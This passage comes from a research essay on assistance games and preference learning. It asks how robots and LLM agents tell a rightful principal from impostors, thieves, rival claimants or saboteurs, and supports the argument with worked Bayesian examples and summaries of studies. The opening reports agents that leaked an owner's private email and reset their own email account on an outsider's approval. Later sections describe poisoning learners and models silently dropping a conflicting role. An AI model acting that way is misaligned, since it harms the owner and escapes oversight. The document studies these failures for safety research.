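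The agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly judged requests by whether they looked harmful. They carried out most requests from people other than their owners, including ones that did nothing for the owner, and refused only those that seemed openly suspicious. When an outsider asked one agent to arrange a meeting with its owner, the agent became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in doing so. Another agent, which had agreed to keep an outsider's secret, proposed resetting its own email account to protect the secret. It asked for confirmation first, but from the outsider, who approved, and the owner had to set up the account again.

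## Why a preference learner serves whoever fills the human role

The preferences θ belong to H, which is a position in the game rather than a particular person. When Colin orders tea, the robot therefore raises its estimate of how much its principal likes tea, instead of inferring that someone other than Ruth gave the order. The record of Ruth's tastes protects her from Colin's orders only while it comes from her alone, and every order he gives goes into it.

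Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their paper on the game by asking that a system align its values with those of "the humans in its environment", which, read literally, would include a burglar. Their formal model has only one human, but no term in the equations changes if another person takes that role.

### Twenty orders for coffee

This illustration, which is not a published result, uses only the ordinary Bayesian update. Ruth's robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers coffee or tea, and assumes that people order the drink they prefer 90 per cent of the time. It brings whichever drink it thinks its principal prefers. A coffee order is nine times as probable if Ruth prefers coffee as if she prefers tea, so each one multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by nine. After twenty coffee orders, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1.

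Colin then takes over the house and orders tea every morning. Each order divides the odds that the robot's principal prefers coffee by nine. After twenty orders the odds are even, and after the twenty-first the robot is 90 per cent sure that its principal prefers tea. Until then it treats his orders as Ruth's mistakes. If he stays for forty mornings before Ruth gets her house back, she will have to order coffee 21 times before the robot prefers to bring it to her.

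Under the robot's assumptions, a coffee drinker would order tea twenty times in a row about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which should make the robot suspicious. But its only other explanation, that a tea drinker ordered coffee by mistake on the first twenty mornings, is about as unlikely. The robot picks whichever is slightly more likely because it doesn't consider the true explanation, that a different person is now ordering.

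A designer can let the robot consider the true explanation, that someone else has taken over, by adding an identity variable for who is filling the human role at each moment and giving each person their own θ. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.001 to someone new having taken over on the morning the orders changed, and expects half of all newcomers to prefer tea. Four orders for tea in a row have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if they come from Ruth and about 0.33 if they come from a newcomer. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.001 gives about 3.3 in 10,000, so a new person is now the likelier explanation.

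More generally, let d be the number of tea orders minus the number of coffee orders since that morning. Then:

odds that someone new has taken over = (0.001 / 0.999) × (1 + 9ᵈ) / 2

| Tea orders in a row | Probability of a new person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 97% |

The starting probability has little effect on the number of orders the robot needs. If it thought a takeover was a thousand times rarer, one chance in a million, it would need seven orders instead of four.

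The newcomer's taste matters much more. If Colin likes coffee too, his orders look just like Ruth's, and the robot's estimate of the probability of a takeover falls towards 0.0005, half its starting value, and stays there. This does no harm at breakfast, but the robot also treats him as Ruth on every other subject, including her medicine. An impostor with preferences opposed to Ruth's who knows how she takes her coffee could therefore avoid detection by ordering it for a few weeks before giving harmful orders.

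### The same orders after a theft, a sale and a change of mind

The robot in this example assumes that Ruth's taste never changes, but people sometimes switch from one drink to another. They may also still be learning what they like. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell discusses someone from a society without tea or coffee, who has to try both to find out. A robot that took their first choice as final would get their preference wrong.

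Suppose the robot also gives a probability of 0.002 to Ruth having switched to tea that morning. After four tea orders, it gives a probability of about 75 per cent to her having changed her mind, 19 per cent to someone new being there, and 6 per cent to her still preferring coffee and repeatedly ordering tea by mistake. More tea orders will rule out the last explanation, but the odds between the first two will stay at four to one in favour of a change of mind, because Ruth would now order in the same way as a stranger who prefers tea.

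If the designer allows for changes of mind but leaves out the identity variable, the robot switches to tea after three of Colin's orders instead of 21. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes two ways to read θ. It can be a fixed account of what a person would want overall, which may have a very complicated connection to how she behaves, or something closer to how she feels from day to day, which fits her behaviour better but is not fixed. A robot built on the second reading is more attentive to whoever gives the orders, whether that is Ruth or Colin.

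Now suppose that Ruth has sold the robot to a neighbour, Dana, who drinks tea. Dana's orders are as probable as Colin's, so they don't change the robot's initial odds of a sale versus a theft. With a camera, the robot can tell Dana from Ruth, and Dana from Colin if it has seen both before, but it can't see that Dana paid for it and Colin didn't.

### Two tastes and no instruction

Even a robot that is certain a new person has arrived has only solved half of the problem. It now holds two estimates, one for the first person, who likes coffee, and one for the present person, who likes tea. Its objective still needs a single θ. Two simple rules would supply one:

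| What happened | Serve whoever now gives the orders | Keep serving the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Colin stole the robot | He gets his tea | The robot still works for Ruth |
| Ruth sold it to Dana | Dana gets her tea | The robot ignores its new owner |
| Ruth changed her mind, and the robot took her for a stranger | Ruth gets her tea | Ruth gets coffee she no longer wants |

Under the first rule, the identity variable makes a theft worse. The robot without one resisted Colin's orders for twenty mornings because it attributed them to Ruth, and it had a lot of evidence about her. A robot with the variable treats that evidence as being about someone else and brings Colin tea after four mornings. The variable protects Ruth only if it is combined with a rule for when a newcomer counts.

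Observing more orders cannot supply this rule. Hadfield-Menell makes a related point about values on AXRP. In his example, a pattern of activity in someone's brain reliably predicts what he will do next. The pattern might be the anticipation of ice cream, which he wants, or the trigger of a tic that he would be glad to lose. Observation can confirm that the pattern predicts the behaviour, but deciding whether it represents a goal requires an assumption about what counts as one. Hadfield-Menell calls the first kind of information objective and the second normative. "Colin is in the hall" is objective in this sense, and "the robot should work for Ruth" is normative. A game that defines H as the principal cannot represent the second statement.

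People who write contracts have a similar difficulty, since no contract covers everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes how they rely on courts, custom and the threat of losing a valuable business relationship to fill the gaps. He wants AI systems to draw on outside institutions in the same way, for instance by letting a machine's objective refer to a measure that someone outside the machine defines or controls. He is writing about the machine's goals, but a register of owners would also fit the description. A robot that consulted one could then distinguish the sale from the theft, although it would still need a way to choose between people who both appear to have a claim.

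### A robot for a customer nobody has met

A manufacturer might reply that the robot is meant to serve whoever fills the human role, since a robot that served one particular person would be useless to almost everyone who might buy it. In the off-switch variant with an unknown customer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the robot's starting belief comes from something like market research, which covers the customer base, not specific individuals.

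Hadfield-Menell says on AXRP that a company with a large user base would fit the starting belief about human preferences to data, while someone studying worst cases should make the range of preferences as broad as possible. Either way, the belief describes what the person in the human role might want, on the assumption that they are entitled to that role.

The variant also shows why a robot needs to notice when its customer changes. Suppose a plan's value is normally distributed across customers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and each customer signals its value to her to the robot with a standard error of 1. Ruth signals 3, so the robot's estimate becomes 2.4 with a variance of 0.8. If the robot allows for some noise in her decisions (β = 1), it defers only when the estimate is within 0.4 of zero, so it carries out the plan without asking.

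Ruth then sells the robot to Dana without clearing its memory. Dana indicates −1, meaning that she would rather the robot didn't go ahead. The robot treats this as a second reading from the same customer, arrives at an estimate of 0.89 with a variance of 0.44, and still goes ahead without asking. If it had returned to its starting belief when Dana took over, it would have estimated −0.8 and left the plan alone. If it had done so and Dana had said nothing, its estimate would have been 0 and it would have asked her.

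So a reset is the right response to a sale. But a thief would also want one, because the robot would then serve him attentively and have no memory of the person he stole it from.

It is reasonable for a home robot to serve whoever fills the human role if something outside the robot reliably controls who can give it orders. Cars work this way, since they go wherever the driver steers, and locks and the law determine who drives. But a stolen car steers the same way when its owner gets it back, whereas a robot that has learned from Colin for forty mornings comes back with his tastes, and Ruth has to find that out and undo it. Colin may not even need to steal the robot, since he can give it orders on any afternoon when Ruth is out.

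Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended their game as a simple model of much messier situations, with complications that include deception and physical coercion. In the most extreme reading they mention, H is the whole human race and R is all AI systems together. No outsider could then fill the human role, because there are no outsiders, but a small group could still speak in everyone's name. Their central lesson, that a machine should be uncertain how good its actions are, applies in all of these cases, but it leaves open whose judgement should settle the uncertainty.

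### Fast learners are easy to take over

Better communication between human and robot shortens the time an impostor needs. If the human can type her wishes, Colin needs one message instead of 21 orders. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, notes that when the human can type, one solution of an assistance game is for her to write down her reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell agrees that such a code can carry a lot of information about what a person wants, but he considers it brittle, because there is no limit to how badly the robot may do if the two sides interpret the code differently. A robot that learns by watching people gets less information, but the mistakes people make when acting for themselves tend to be in proportion to what is at stake.

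The block-building robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac presents the same choice. If the robot assumes that people build as though they were alone, one block placed at the side can raise its belief in the shape that requires that block from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), so a robot that starts at 5 per cent can reach only 9.5 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac count this ceiling as a defect. They argue that a robot that reads the block as a message gives people more control over the outcome, even if it is wrong about whether they mean to teach it. But if the robot's first guess came from long experience of its owner, the ceiling would keep a stranger from overturning that guess with one move.

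### What Russell and Hadfield-Menell say about bad users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a co-author of both original papers, argues that a machine that studies human motives need not copy them, any more than criminologists become criminals. He is answering the common worry that a machine that learns from people will learn to be as wicked as they are. In his example, a machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education learns how much he wants them to do well, without learning to take bribes itself.

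The assistance game does avoid this problem with imitation, but the machine still acts on the preferences it learns. If H is the official, it works to get his children educated, and if H is Colin, it helps Colin. So a robot that would never copy a burglary can still help a burglar. Russell treats deliberate misuse as a separate problem that a well-designed assistant does not remove and that belongs to governance and enforcement.

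On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell comes closest to this subject when he discusses how people behave once they know how a learning system works. Some users of recommender systems, for example, avoid clicking on a link because they don't want to see more like it. He thinks it is worth asking how people might "adapt to exploit components of your learning algorithm", ideally in good ways, and adds that the question also matters when the setting is not cooperative. He mentions data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from, as one of the practical complications that are moving AI design away from the pure Bayesian reasoner. He does not build these behaviours into the assistance game.

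### A Minecraft assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Recent work has made assistance games much larger and faster to solve without changing who the human is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies used fewer than twenty. The game takes place on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The human can see the plan of a house, which is θ here, and the assistant can't. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

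A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after several improvements, it built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their program extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and the program uses these predictions to search ahead before choosing its own move. With a simulated human partner, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the partner needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

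The assistant also needs a realistic partner to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight simulated humans with them. Programs that only maximized the score built far faster than people, and programs that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to the players' speed and trained the best assistants. With this partner, the new assistant built 26 per cent of the house, compared with 3 per cent for one trained to imitate an expert human helper.

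Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house with different helpers. On average, participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone.

The person who gives the cues is always the person who holds the plan. Because the simulated human is a model with a memory, it can represent a mixture of players with different levels of skill. Adding an identity variable would require a mixture of players with different plans, in which one player could replace another halfway through building the house.

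Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them. Suppose a vandal logged in instead and broke a correctly placed block in a wall. The assistant has no way to represent a vandal, so it could treat the break as an accident, or infer that it had misread the plan and help him take down the wall.

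Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way. Tasks from a large collection would replace the house plans, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The collection would determine what the assistant expects users to want. Leaving out harmful tasks might make the assistant slow to believe that a user wants something harmful, but a thief with an ordinary request would look like any other user.

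### Preferences that change every round

The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the human's θ to differ in every round. The assistant learns from the human's actions and from the scores that both players receive. When Colin is in the human role, those scores measure how well the assistant has pleased Colin.

The method's guaranteed share is about 63 per cent of the best possible score. In the general version, the total shortfall from that share grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. A faster version takes only four times as many, but the human and the assistant must first agree on a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into complete strategies for the assistant. When the human wants a new strategy, she spells it out and the assistant adopts it at once. The codebook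 is meant for speed, but it would also work rather like a password, because an impostor who knew it could reprogram the assistant with one sequence of actions, while one who didn't would have to train it by trial and error.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences, however erratic, to be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it can fail if an adversary picks each preference after watching the earlier rounds. In their example there are three possible preferences, the human has two signals, and the players score a point whenever the assistant names the right preference. Because the human and the assistant choose their strategies separately, the adversary can always find a preference that they will get right at most half the time. The best fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, so the players fall short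 of that pair by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they learn.

If Colin's arrival counts as a change in θ, the guarantee covers him when the dates of his visits are set in advance, but not when he decides whether to come after seeing how the robot behaves, as a careful intruder would. Even when the guarantee holds, giving Colin what he wants for a morning raises the average score as much as giving Ruth what she wants.

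## When several people may be the principal

Ruth and her brother Tom claim the robot from their late mother's house under different wills, only one of which is valid. If they owned the robot jointly, both their preferences would count, and most published work on assistance with several humans deals with that case. Much of that work also applies to Ruth and Tom, because a robot that can learn nothing more about the wills makes the same choice as a robot that serves them both.

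### A probability that works like a weight

Applying the office-supplies game to rival claimants shows why, though this is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose the robot knows that Ruth wants only paperclips, that Tom wants only staples, and that each item is worth 1 to the person who wants it. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its credence (degree of belief) that Ruth is the rightful principal is c.

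Ninety paperclips are worth 90 if Ruth is the rightful principal and nothing if Tom is, so on average they are worth 90c, where c is the probability that Ruth is the principal. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − c) on average, and the mixed batch is worth 50 either way. Suppose instead that Ruth and Tom own the robot jointly, and its designer gives Ruth's wishes a weight of c and Tom's a weight of 1 − c. The weighted totals are again 90c, 90(1 − c) and 50, so the robot makes the same batch in both cases.

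| Credence in Ruth | What the robot makes | Ruth's paperclips | Average value to the rightful principal | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90 staples | 0 | 54 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 90 paperclips | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 90 paperclips | 90 | 81 | 9 |

As in the original game, the robot changes its choice when its credence in Ruth crosses 4/9 or 5/9, about 0.44 and 0.56. If Tom's will is a forgery, it only has to be plausible enough to bring that credence below 0.56 for Ruth to lose 40 of her 90 paperclips. If the credence falls below 0.44, she loses them all.

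The two problems differ in the last column. Joint owners both count, so there is nothing to check. With rival claimants, a perfect check of the wills lets the robot make 90 of the right item every time. At a credence of 0.7, this raises the average from 63 to 90, a gain of 27. The gain is largest, at 40, when the robot would otherwise make the mixture.

Errors can make this check worthless, just as they can with the check on who is in the hall. At a credence of 0.7, a check that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 9, but one that is right less than about 65 per cent of the time is worth nothing.

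Weights and probabilities also behave differently when more people arrive. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to everyone in the room, and Tom brings a friend who also wants staples. Ninety staples are now worth 60 on average and the mixture is worth 50, so the robot chooses the staples and Ruth gets nothing. If the robot instead uses probabilities of who the principal is, these must add up to 1, and a friend with no will of his own gets no share, so the robot's choice doesn't change.

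A person can sway either kind of robot by exaggerating. If Tom persuades the robot that each staple is worth 2 to him, the mixed batch is worth 65 on average at a credence of 0.7, more than the 63 from paperclips. Ruth then loses 40 paperclips, although the evidence about the wills has not changed.

### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved a general version of this equivalence. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Their Mixture Lemma says that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two principals exactly when it is the best policy for a robot that serves only one of them, where a weighted coin decides which one and the robot cannot see the toss. The coin's probabilities are the weights on the two principals.

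The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the principals share beliefs, a Pareto-optimal robot maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell show that the weights cannot stay fixed when the principals disagree about the facts.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. No fixed weights produce this policy, because with fixed weights the colour makes no difference to which division is best.

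A Pareto-optimal robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot then observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought the cake was nine times as likely to be red as Bob did. If it is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and she gets the cake. The arithmetic is the same as in a Bayesian update, but the robot is settling a bet between two people it works for, rather than learning which of them it works for.

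Ruth and Tom could use such a bet to settle their dispute. Suppose each is 90 per cent sure that a handwriting expert will rule in their favour. If they agree that the robot will make whatever the winner wants, each expects 81 items, compared with 50 from the mixture, so both should welcome the expert. If Tom knows that his will is forged and expects to lose nine times in ten, he expects only 9 items from the agreement and would rather keep the mixture, so his refusal would be evidence against him. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's real beliefs, so their model does not cover a forger who pretends to be confident.

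The rule gives more weight to whoever forecasts better, even on subjects unrelated to the will. Suppose Tom gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Ruth gives it 0.5. If it rains, Tom's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the robot switches from the mixture to 90 staples. This can be part of a sensible bargain between joint owners, but it would be a mistake with rival claimants, because rain is no evidence about who inherited the robot.

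The rule does protect the principals against outsiders. Anyone who is not a principal when the robot starts work has a weight of zero. Good forecasts only multiply that weight, so Colin's would stay at zero even if he forecast the weather perfectly for a year. The protection depends on the robot attributing observations and beliefs to the right people, and on someone having listed the right principals beforehand.

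### Why several people have reason to mislead the robot

In Critch and Russell's model, the principals choose a policy together and then leave the robot to carry it out. In an assistance game, by contrast, people keep acting, and the robot learns from what they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their game to a group of humans with competing objectives, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) does so.

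A single human gains by showing the robot what she wants. With several people, the robot tries to maximize a combined score, such as the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person cares only about their own reward. The game is no longer fully cooperative, and a person may do better by misleading the robot about what they want.

Suppose Ruth and Tom are joint owners with milder tastes. Her θ, the value she puts on a paperclip, is 0.9 and his is 0.3. The robot averages the two to get 0.6 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 81 to her and 27 to him. If Tom behaves as though he had no use for paperclips, the average falls to 0.45 and the robot makes 50 of each. Tom gains 23 by exaggerating, and Ruth loses 31.

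*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves that problems of this kind are almost unavoidable when a procedure turns the choices of several people into one outcome without using chance. Such a procedure is straightforward if everyone always has a move that is best for them whatever the others do. If people may rank the outcomes in any order, such a procedure is straightforward only if it has at most two possible outcomes or one person can dictate the result.

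The averaging robot is not straightforward. Suppose Tom's θ is 0.5, so he likes the mixed batch best. To get it, he has to report 0.11 or less if Ruth reports 1, and 0.89 or more if she reports 0, so he can't choose well without guessing what she will report.

Gibbard later extended the theorem to procedures that use chance. The straightforward ones are random mixtures of procedures with two possible outcomes and procedures in which one person does all the choosing. For example, the robot could draw lots between Ruth and Tom and obey the winner, and neither would have a reason to lie. But if they are rival claimants and the robot gives Ruth a 0.7 chance of winning, to match its credence that she is the principal, the lottery is worth 52 on average to the rightful principal, compared with 63 if the robot makes paperclips.

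When several people claim to be the principal, dictatorship is the right answer, because the rightful principal should decide alone. The theorem allows dictatorship but doesn't identify which claimant the robot should obey.

Getting rival claimants to state their preferences honestly doesn't protect the rightful one either. In the office-supplies game, nobody ever ranks the mixed batch last, and when preferences are restricted in this way, there are rules that give people no reason to lie. For example, the robot could make a single kind only when both people ask for that kind, and the mixture otherwise. Ruth and Tom would then do best to name their real favourites. But if Tom's will is forged, he still truthfully names staples, and Ruth loses 40 paperclips because the robot makes the mixture.

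### Making a misleading choice expensive

Fickinger and colleagues looked for a way around Gibbard's theorem by studying what people give up when they mislead a robot. In their bandit game, several people take turns choosing from a set of options, or "arms". Each person knows what every arm is worth to them and receives that reward when they choose it. The robot sees their choices but not their rewards, then picks an arm for everybody. To make rewards comparable, the researchers assume that each person's values for all the arms add up to 1, which rules out Tom's trick of doubling the value of a staple.

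Suppose Tom's favourite arm is worth 0.6 to him and his second choice 0.4. Each time he picks an arm other than his favourite, he gives up at least 0.2. Misleading the robot this way can gain him at most 0.6, because the robot chooses only once. If he has more than six turns and misleads it on more than half of them, he loses more than he could gain.

The general condition has the same form. Let R be the value of a person's best arm, Δ the gap between it and the next best, and T the number of turns. Any strategy that picks the best arm in less than a share γ of the turns is worse than an honest one, whatever the others do, if

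T > R / ((1 − γ)Δ)

With Tom's numbers, it takes more than 6 turns to rule out that he is dishonest on more than half of his turns, and more than 30 to rule out that he is dishonest on more than a tenth of them. If the robot takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote, the first standard is enough, because a person has to mislead the robot at least half the time to change that vote.

This argument assumes that the robot acts only once. If it repeats its choice 1,000 times, Tom can gain up to 600 by misleading it, and the argument holds only with more than 6,000 turns. Users have plenty of reason to mislead a home robot that learns from them for a few weeks and then works for years.

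In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate how much weight people must give their own demonstrations for honesty to be their best choice. A person's payoff is β times the reward from their own demonstration, plus the reward from what the robot does afterwards. (This β is unrelated to the noise parameter of the off-switch game.) If no action is worth more than M to anyone, and a person's best action beats every worse one by at least γ (here a gap in reward), then everyone demonstrates honestly once β is greater than M/γ, because a false choice loses at least βγ and gains at most M. Fickinger and colleagues state the bound for demonstrations of any length, but it is safe only for a single choice. One false step in a ten-step demonstration could change all ten of the robot's later steps, so β would have to be ten times as large.

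Smaller stakes also reduce the incentive to vote falsely. Suppose three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. Your values for the options sum to 1. If one of the others votes for your second choice and the other for your third, voting for your favourite produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so you gain by voting falsely if it is worth more than 1/3. If you also receive the value of the option you vote for (β = 1), voting falsely benefits you only if twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your favourite plus 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this cuts the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote falsely from 1/3 to 1/9.

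Even when people choose honestly, the robot learns only which option each person likes best. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. In one of their mechanisms, the robot lets people receive a reward only for options they have not chosen before, so they choose in order of preference and reveal a complete ranking.

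### An impostor with nothing at stake

The mechanism works only if a misleading demonstration hurts the person who gives it. If Colin sends orders to Ruth's robot from his own flat, β is 0 for him because he doesn't eat the breakfasts he orders. Misleading orders don't hurt him, so no number of turns makes honesty worthwhile for him.

Fickinger and colleagues discuss the real case of Tay, a Twitter chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned to converse from the messages people sent it. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because sending a racist message from one has consequences for its author. But this deterrent depends on the account identifying the real author, since an impostor using a colleague's stolen password would put only the colleague's reputation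 at risk.

If Colin moves into Ruth's house, he does have a stake, since he has to live with the heating and the meals he chooses. The mechanism then gives him a reason to show the robot what he really wants, which makes it easier for the robot to serve him. The robot adds his wishes to Ruth's, because in the multi-principal game everyone who demonstrates is a principal.

If an impostor with preferences opposed to Ruth's demonstrated them honestly, his reward for every action would be the opposite of hers. The two rewards would always sum to zero, so the robot would have no reason to prefer any action. If it instead weighted each reward by the probability that the person is the principal, it would do what is best for Ruth as long as its credence in her was above one half, because his share would shrink her reward without changing the order of the options. At a credence of 0.52, Ruth would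 therefore lose 40 paperclips if the other claimant merely wanted staples, but none if he hated her paperclips and wanted nothing else.

### Language models with conflicting users

Language models now take instructions from several people at once, in shared chats and in offices. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty of doing this to the format of the training data. A conversation usually has a single "user" position, and software that serves several people writes all their messages into it, with each name as ordinary text. Like H in the assistance game, the user is a position that anyone can occupy, and someone who can write into it can also put another person's name on a message.

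Yang and colleagues describe the task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about rank and access. The weights are set externally, and the model is given each user's rank. In one test, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks the model to continue it. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of 26 models at choosing which requests to accept, scoring 97.3 out of 100. Carrying out requests was harder when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped from 94.2 per cent with compatible requests to 86.8 per cent with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's dropped from about 86 to 62.

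In a second test, which is closer to the problem of impostors, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and some users pretend to have permission to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for keeping secrets but only 60.4 for helping the people who did have permission. A robot that doubts everyone in the hall fails Ruth in the same way. Yang and colleagues recommend that software outside the model check who is authorized.

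Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study an agent that works for one person while it talks to another, for example when it negotiates with a seller. The agent has to stay loyal to its principal without refusing the principal's cooperative requests. Some of the 13 leading models they tested did much better than others across 75 conversations. Unlike Ruth and Tom's robot, the agent can tell whose side it should be on, because the principal and the other party use separate channels.

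A model given two instructions of equal standing often follows one without mentioning the conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposed roles at once, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models identified the roles as incompatible in 72 per cent of cases when asked directly, but in only 22 per cent of responses while doing the tasks. They followed one role and dropped the other in 45 per cent of responses, and in the buyer and seller case they favoured the buyer far more often. If Ruth's robot behaved like this, she might find only staples on the table and never learn that someone else was claiming to own the robot.

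The robot could instead tell both claimants about the conflict and ask them how to resolve it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether models leave such decisions to their users. Two people rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. In the main cases, choosing the option with the highest total rating led to a different recommendation from choosing the one that was best for the less satisfied person. When nobody had said who should choose between these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus went ahead and recommended an option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users kept that decision for themselves and told the models to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked.

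It is reasonable to ask joint owners which rule the robot should use, but asking rival claimants lets the impostor help choose it. Tom would favour a rule that puts the less satisfied person first. Under that rule the robot makes 50 of each even when it is 99 per cent sure that the house is Ruth's, because making 90 paperclips would leave Tom with nothing. Only a weighted sum takes into account the probability that Tom's preferences shouldn't count.

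Du, Lee and Yang all tell the model which users or roles to serve. Outside such tests, assistants often have to work this out themselves. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, reports that they may accept superficial signs of identity as proof that someone is the owner. They may also store what an outsider tells them and act on it later, when only the owner is giving orders.

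## Inferring a reward from demonstrators who may be hostile

Ruth and Tom want different things, but each usually acts on what they want. A robot that learns by watching people may also meet a demonstrator who deliberately shows it the wrong thing. Suppose Ruth keeps her medicine in the fridge because it spoils if it gets warm. Colin wants it to spoil, so while the robot watches, he puts every new box on a sunny windowsill.

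A robot that only copied Colin would leave medicine on windowsills. Inverse reinforcement learning can do more damage because the inferred reward function carries Colin's sabotage over to new situations. The robot concludes that its principal wants warm medicine, and it may find other ways to provide it, such as unplugging the fridge.

Colin doesn't have to supply all the demonstrations. Suppose Ruth chooses the fridge 95 per cent of the time and Colin 5 per cent, and the robot thinks it is watching one noisily rational person with β = 1. It then infers how much more the fridge is worth to that person than the windowsill (these figures are an illustration, not a published result):

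| Colin's share of the demonstrations | How often the robot sees the fridge | Inferred advantage of the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 25% | 73% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 28% | −0.97 |

The robot's conclusion reverses when Colin supplies more than half of the demonstrations, but its behaviour can change at a much smaller share. If the fridge is in the cellar and Ruth loses 1 by waiting for each trip there, the robot stops going once Colin's share reaches about 24 per cent. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that in a standard version of the method, a robot that treats all the demonstrators as one expert performs exactly as well as they do on average, provided they supply equal amounts of data.

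### The same behaviour from opposite motives

In every situation, someone who works perfectly against a reward R behaves exactly like someone who works perfectly for −R. Colin, who is sabotaging Ruth, puts the boxes where someone who wanted warm medicine would put them. Watching him do other tasks doesn't help show which he is, because the two would act alike there too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because each one fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof pairs each reward function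 with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd: the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, or hates everything they do and always picks what they like least. Given a description of the behaviour, a program needs only a few more lines to produce any of these. A sensible explanation, such as that Ruth wants to stay healthy but forgets her pills on busy mornings, also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes its program longer, though they do not prove it.

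"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity cannot separate a reward from its opposite. If we take any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour and reverse both the reward and the planner, the person now wants the opposite and pursues it backwards. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is about as long because it needs only two more minus signs. The robot also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

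*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that draws on this result, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. This hardly matters to a forecaster, who can use either theory, but Ruth's robot has to decide where to put the medicine. If it starts 90 per cent sure that the demonstrator is honest rather than a perfect saboteur, it will still be 90 per cent sure after a million demonstrations.

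### Assumptions that settle the question

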